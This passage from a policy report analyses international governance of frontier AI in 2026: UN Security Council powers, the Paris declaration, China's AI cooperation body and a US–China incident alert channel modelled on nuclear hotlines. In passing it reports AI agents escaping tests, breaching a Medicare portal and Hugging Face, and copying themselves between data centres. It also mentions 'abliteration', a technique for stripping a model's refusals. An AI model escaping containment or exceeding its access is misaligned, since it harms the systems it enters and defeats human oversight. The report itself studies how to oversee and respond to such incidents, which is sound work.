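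The other permanent members took their own positions rather than simply backing one side. Shang and Tan report that Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted people to keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls. In practice, this is close to the American view. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and that companies are open about it. France's Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen supervision.

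As it stands, China's position would require little of it. "Global governance" could mean a forum where every country gets to speak or foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre, and nothing in Fu's reported remarks committed China to the second. On the American side, Kratsios objected to dialogue turning into governance but did not reject dialogue itself. The two countries might therefore agree to exchange information even though they could not agree on a regulator.

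### What the Council could order

The UN Charter lets the Security Council decide what counts as a threat to peace, and the Council has read this power broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could legally say the same of an AI system capable of helping someone start an epidemic.

Once it had made such a finding, the Council could do several things that no other UN body can:

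- It could place the same duty on every state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Resolution 1373 required all UN members to make financing terrorism a crime. A similar resolution could require them to make AI developers report any escape from a test within three days.
- It could impose sanctions, for example by ordering all states to stop selling chips to a particular laboratory.
- It could create inspectors. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and set up a special commission to check.
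- It could authorise force if it thought that sanctions would not be enough.

These orders bind states, so the United States would have to use its own laws to make OpenAI comply. Iraq is also a misleading precedent for AI because it had just lost a war and no permanent member was willing to protect it.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, and an abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, so the United States could not have vetoed putting AI on the Council's agenda.

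Under one exception in the Charter, a state that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. If Australia took the Medicare breach to the Council as a dispute with the United States, the United States should in principle abstain. However, members have rarely applied this rule, and Australia could get only a recommendation from it.

The Council could therefore act against a reckless laboratory in a country that no permanent member protects, but not against one in the United States or China, where most frontier development takes place. It could still impose a general duty that all five permanent members would tolerate. They might accept a duty to report escaped AI agents, because each would want to know about the others' accidents.

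Security Council members can find it hard to agree even on mild wording in a non-binding statement, which all fifteen must accept. In September 2026 the Council prepared a statement on terrorism, its first on the subject in five years, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports tense talks over how the statement should refer to new technology.

If a permanent member vetoes a resolution, the General Assembly must debate the veto within ten working days. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so it could recommend the same measures by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, but it could not oblige anyone to carry them out.

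### The call for a new institution

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published an appeal they had organised, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it. By the time the Dutch government released it on 22 September, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026). These countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

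The leaders first ask companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. Only a law can make a test mandatory, so this is a task for the governments that signed. Testing before release would also miss agents used internally, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

Governments are to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The most ambitious part is a request that UN members "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed levels of ability. This wording does not commit anyone to creating the institution, and the call does not specify whether the institution would do the checking itself or only help others do it.

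The third task is the most original. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports a country to its board after finding a problem with that country's conduct. The new institution would hold a meeting because a technology had become more dangerous, even if nobody had broken a rule. Governments could then respond before an accident without having to accuse each other of anything.

For this to work, members would have to agree in advance on the score that triggers a meeting, the number of attempts, and who runs the test. Suppose they agree to meet when a model can break into a simulated power grid in at least half of its attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute tests a new American model, which succeeds in six attempts out of ten. A result from only ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the United States could reasonably say that the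 model had not reached the threshold.

They would also need to decide what happens after the line is crossed. If the meeting has no fixed agenda, governments may only exchange statements. It would be more useful if crossing the line automatically triggered steps such as stronger protection for the model's weights and a warning to electricity companies, but the call mentions no such steps.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. This did not always mean opposition. Britain was preparing its own Manchester Compact, France was about to chair the Council meeting, and Britain, France and Japan later signed a similar text in Paris. The absence of the United States and China matters much more, because an institution without them could write standards and hold meetings but could not verify what happens inside American and Chinese companies.

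The Netherlands signed the call and could threaten to withhold its chipmaking machines, but the call does not mention this. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed that week's appeals by world leaders but said the situation required practical solutions.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

France tried to include companies as well. On 9 November 2026, governments and AI developers signed a declaration that the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The American and Chinese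 governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

The most useful promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, which the September call largely leaves out. The commitment might have shortened the intrusion at Hugging Face, which Barrot dates from 9 to 13 July, but only if OpenAI's staff had noticed what their agents were doing. It cannot help with copied weights, because those are outside the developer's control.

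The developers also recognise the importance of addressing "abliteration", a technique that edits an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they promise no particular measure. Governments recognise a need to clarify who is responsible when an AI system causes large-scale damage in another country. They also commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, which would help uncover the incidents that Barrot suspects nobody has reported.

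Elsewhere the wording is loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Anthropic declined to submit a model to Britain's institute in September, and under this wording it could probably decline again without breaking its promise. The signatories will share information about incidents but agree only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadlines or penalties.

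Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and said that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The deadline would fall just before the G20's leaders meet in Manchester, so governments could in theory settle the main points there and bring them to the UN.

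The Secretary-General can draw the Security Council's attention to a threat but cannot make rules for states. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves nearly all of the work to a successor. A year is also very short for a framework that includes every country. Two years after it opened for signature, the Council of Europe's convention on AI still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force, even though it involves far fewer countries and imposes modest duties.

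### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's plan for an international body has produced a treaty, unlike the September call. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, with its seat in Shanghai.

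*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that Guterres attended. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. The United States is not a member. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI.

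After signing a treaty that creates an organisation, a country usually has to ratify it through its own procedures before being bound by it. Most such treaties take effect once a set number of countries have ratified them.

International organisations typically have an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a permanent staff. For severe risks, it matters most whether any of these bodies can demand information from a member, test a model or penalise a breach. Stan's account of the agreement mentions a seat and a general aim but no such powers. Li's proposal also dealt mainly with sharing technology. On this evidence, the organisation spreads access to AI and Chinese influence over AI rules, but has no authority over a dangerous project in China or anywhere else.

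As with the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, members could use good models to defend their own systems and might accept safety rules in return for access, but attackers could use the same models.

China could give the organisation a real safety role with little sacrifice. It could promise that every model Chinese companies share with members will first pass a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons, and let experts from countries such as Brazil or Kazakhstan observe the test. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this would reduce a danger that the American-led groups cannot address. It would also show whether China is willing to apply the global governance it supports to its own developers.

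Some Western governments are likely to see the organisation as a rival bloc, and its membership gives them reason to. Yet a developing country has few other ways to influence AI governance. It is not in the G7, it probably has no AI safety institute, and the United States opposes global governance at the UN. If the Western and Chinese groups wrote different safety tests, developers might choose whichever was easier to pass. The UN panel, which has members from both sides, could reduce that problem by comparing the tests.

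### Wide membership, speed and expertise

Involving every country has practical advantages. An escaped AI agent can break into a system anywhere, so a reporting network that leaves out most countries will miss some victims. As training costs fall, new developers will also appear in more countries, and a country that helped write the rules is more likely to apply them.

Large groups are slow to act when everyone must agree. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a text, independently of the others. A group of 21 would then agree about 65 per cent of the time, and all 193 UN members only about 2 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the difficulty of getting so many governments to agree explains why universal texts tend to be vague.

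The General Assembly can avoid this by voting, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes over American objections. That worked because the panel needs only published evidence from the United States. An inspectorate approved by the same vote would be useless if American companies refused to admit its staff.

Expertise is also concentrated, since most people who can test a frontier model well work for developers, a few universities or the larger safety institutes. The UN has to balance regions when it appoints experts, which makes its panel more credible in Africa and Latin America but does not give it hands-on access to the newest systems. The international network of safety institutes has that access, but it has only ten members, and China is not one of them.

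The network could write the tests, and the UN panel could review them and explain the results to countries without an institute. China would be more likely to accept a test that its own scientists on the panel had examined. Neither body would need new legal powers for this, and the General Assembly could ask for it by majority vote. The United States could refuse to take part, but the other nine members of the network could still share their methods with the panel.

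## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China did not join the September call or the Paris declaration, but in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks. The agreement commits them to much less than the joint halt that MIRI proposes, and they made it in the same week that they disagreed at the UN about global governance. Finance and trade officials negotiated it, so it is a useful test of whether economic institutions can deal with severe AI risks.

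### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to discuss safety and misuse, including misuse by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry's department for North America, treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations and objected to American controls on chip exports. Neither government would resolve the other's complaint, and they had no smaller task to work on together.

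In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the two governments argued mostly about chips.

Interest in safety talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, the US Treasury began working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their systems. This work gave Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent a practical reason to care about dangerous models.

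Trump visited Beijing that May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo had just accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them while competing. Bessent was more definite, saying the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

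### The September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He made the proposal at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion.

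China accepted within days. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that He and Bessent would lead an AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations. They had already held the first session, the ministry said, and the next would take place by the end of November. The dialogue was seventh on the ministry's list of ten results, after coal, farm products and financial services.

The governments confirmed the deal at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while the Chinese text kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each text gives the incident channel one sentence. The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree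 to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nobody has explained which channel a government would use if an escaped AI agent got into a military network.

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the direct alert channel and methods for testing advanced models as expected subjects.

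Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

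The next day Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A human can be involved without having much control, for example when a general takes ten minutes to approve a list of 500 targets chosen by software.

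It is unclear whether He and Bessent held the separate round they had promised for November. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. If the round took place in Shenzhen, it led to no announced rules for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

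### How an alert would work

Bessent wants each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments have not published a deadline or a definition of an incident either.

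*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, pointed to the same gaps. It urged negotiators to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A person involved on the Chinese side had told the account that September's talks were too short for such details.

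The threshold is the hardest of these to set. If only national security events count, the Medicare breach might not have qualified, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. The intrusion at Hugging Face might not have qualified either, because Hugging Face is a private company. Yet both were signs that agents could escape from tests, which a rival government would most want to know before a worse incident. A lower threshold would produce more messages and embarrassment, but it would also give both sides practice in using the channel.

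How quickly a warning arrives depends on companies as well as governments. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to tell Australia. A rule requiring developers and governments to pass on a warning within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 83 days to about 57. The remaining delay came from OpenAI's slow review of its own logs, which a telephone line between Washington and Beijing cannot speed up. Each country would need a domestic law or understanding that makes its developers look for such incidents and report them.

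The sender may also hold back details that would help hackers. The first alert could describe where the agent is and how to block it, while the sender waits to disclose any previously unknown software flaw until companies have fixed it.

A government that receives an alert must also decide whether to believe it. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its electricity grid and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that the United States reports 90 per cent of its accidents and would disguise 10 per cent of its attacks as accidents. An alert would then raise the chance of an accident from 50 to 90 per cent, and the absence of an alert would lower it to 10 per cent. But if the United States would disguise 60 per cent of its attacks, an alert would raise the chance only to 60 per cent. To be credible, an alert therefore needs to come with something that an attacker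 would be reluctant to supply, such as the agent's logs or help in shutting it down. Having a channel also creates a danger, because an accident that a government fails to report will look more like an attack than it would have without the channel.

### Hotlines and accident notices

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a hotline, which at first used teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty remark or a bad translation, and operators tested the line every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying only to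 aid the ship. An AI alert would similarly explain an alarming event before the other side guessed at what it meant.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another closely, and some had collided. The agreement banned specific acts, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships in a mock attack, and naval officers met every year to review incidents. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The officers understood the technical details, worked mostly out of public view, and had rules for judging complaints. The AI channel so far has no equivalent rules. An obvious one would bar both countries from testing hacking agents on networks connected to the internet.

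Nuclear risk reduction centres opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Their staff work day and night and send messages in fixed formats, including notice of ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Most were routine, which was useful because staff on both sides knew the system worked and could recognise an unusual message. After Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, it said it would continue the launch notices, which a separate agreement requires.

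The closest legal model is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet Union announced nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. If an accident may send significant radiation into another country, the state responsible must immediately report its time, place and nature, and then provide any information that would help others protect themselves. Every member names a contact point that can receive messages at any hour.

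| Channel | What prompts a message | Who handles it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision | Duty operators, for the leaders | As soon as possible |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres and planned hazards to ships | Naval officers | Usually 3–5 days' notice of planned hazards |
| Risk reduction centres, 1988 | Missile launches and other events listed in treaties | Staff on duty day and night | At least 24 hours before a launch |
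| Accident convention, 1986 | An accident that may send significant radiation abroad | National contact points and the IAEA | Immediately |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "Serious" incidents, not yet defined | Not announced | Not announced |

These arrangements also failed at times. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin opened the case used to order a nuclear strike. Sending a warning to the wrong office, as OpenAI did when it wrote to a public inbox in Australia, can be almost as bad as sending none. The accident convention also has no penalties. Russia denied being the source of a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that drifted over Europe in 2017, despite strong evidence that it was.

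China's record with crisis lines is a particular worry. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. American officials tend to see such lines as a way to manage a crisis, while Chinese officials have often treated answering as a concession to withhold from a country that has behaved badly. Scheduled messages would help, because a government that exchanges a test message every morning does not have to make a political decision to pick up the phone. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for getting the two governments into the habit of talking before an emergency.

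### Whether finance and trade officials can run it

One argument for leaving the talks with economic officials is that Bessent and He report to leaders who make the important decisions personally, and both countries want something from the other matters the two men handle. By September their teams had held eight rounds of trade talks, whereas the diplomats who met in Geneva in 2024 did not hold a second round. Economic officials also had meetings already scheduled, so they could go from a proposal to an agreement in less than a week. The Treasury also knows something about banks, which are among the most likely targets, because it already works with them on their defences.

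The same arrangement makes safety easy to use as a bargaining chip. The truce that suspends some tariffs and export restrictions now expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks collapsed, China could cancel the AI dialogue to show displeasure, or the United States could withhold it to win a concession on rare earths. China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, although these talks and meetings had not caused the dispute.

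The second problem is expertise. A Treasury official who receives a message at 3 a.m. about an agent copying itself between data centres needs someone on hand who can judge how fast it will spread and what would stop it. Neither government has said such people will be on duty. It was also odd for a Treasury secretary to announce an understanding on military operations in a television interview, with no text that a commander could follow. But experts are of limited use until someone with authority gives them a task. The technical ministries attended the Geneva talks, and their presence did not produce a result.

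Economic officials should keep negotiating while a separate office runs the channel. That office should have technical staff and written orders to keep the line open whatever happens to tariffs. During the Cold War, leaders and diplomats similarly made the agreements, and duty officers or naval staff carried them out.

The channel is therefore a counterexample to the broadest form of the claim that economic institutions cannot deal with severe AI risks. Trade talks achieved in September what security officials had not managed in 2024. But the channel does not refute the stronger claims about trade law, because it relies on no trade rule, gives nobody access to a laboratory, and carries no known penalty for silence. The two countries used the working relationship between their trade negotiators, which lasts only as long as both leaders want it.

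### Trading chips for safety

China has most wanted to discuss chips. Leaving them out made the September deal possible, because the United States could agree to it without reopening export controls. It also removed the main thing the United States could offer in exchange for more demanding promises, such as letting outsiders test Chinese models before release.

Supporters of trading chips for safety commitments argue that safety rules need an incentive, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. The United States could, for example, license a fixed number of chips each year as long as Chinese developers submitted their open-weight models to an agreed test for biological misuse. Because the licences would be yearly, China would have a reason to keep its promise.

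The objection is that a buyer keeps the chips after breaking the promise. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 chips comparable to the H100 could perform the estimated computation used to train GPT-4 in under six days. The trade could speed up the race it was meant to make safer. The offer may also be worth less than it seems. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If so, chips better than the H200 would still tempt it, but those are the ones Washington least wants to sell.

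American policy is moving away from a trade in any case. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the détente. The dialogue has survived them so far, which is some evidence that keeping it separate from the controls protects it.

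### How far the talks should go

Bessent envisions a modest dialogue in which the two sides would compare ways of testing models and warn each other of accidents, while the United States would keep trying to stay ahead. He said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading, and that Washington meant to put in place "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them to the world. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept that description, because it does not treat the two sides as equals.

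Others want the dialogue to produce obligations. Abiri proposes that it next address what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a side that does not report. Researchers who favour a halt or a conditional treaty see notification as the first stage of something closer to arms control.

Sceptics such as Lewis think that even talking helps China, which might use the talks to slow the United States. The White House memo on theft also gives American officials reason to fear that Chinese experts would learn how the best models work. These are serious objections to a treaty that limits training, or to showing Chinese inspectors a developer's code, but they are weak objections to an incident channel. A warning that an agent has escaped would not reveal how to build one, and no American company would have to slow down to send it. Comparing test methods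 carries a little more risk, especially for tests of dangerous biology, but the two sides could begin with methods that safety institutes have already published.

The disagreement between the modest and ambitious camps does not have to be settled yet. The nuclear risk reduction centres began with a short list of messages, and later treaties added thousands more. An AI channel could grow the same way if the two governments first named the offices that will answer, agreed on a few incidents they must always report, and sent each other a test message.
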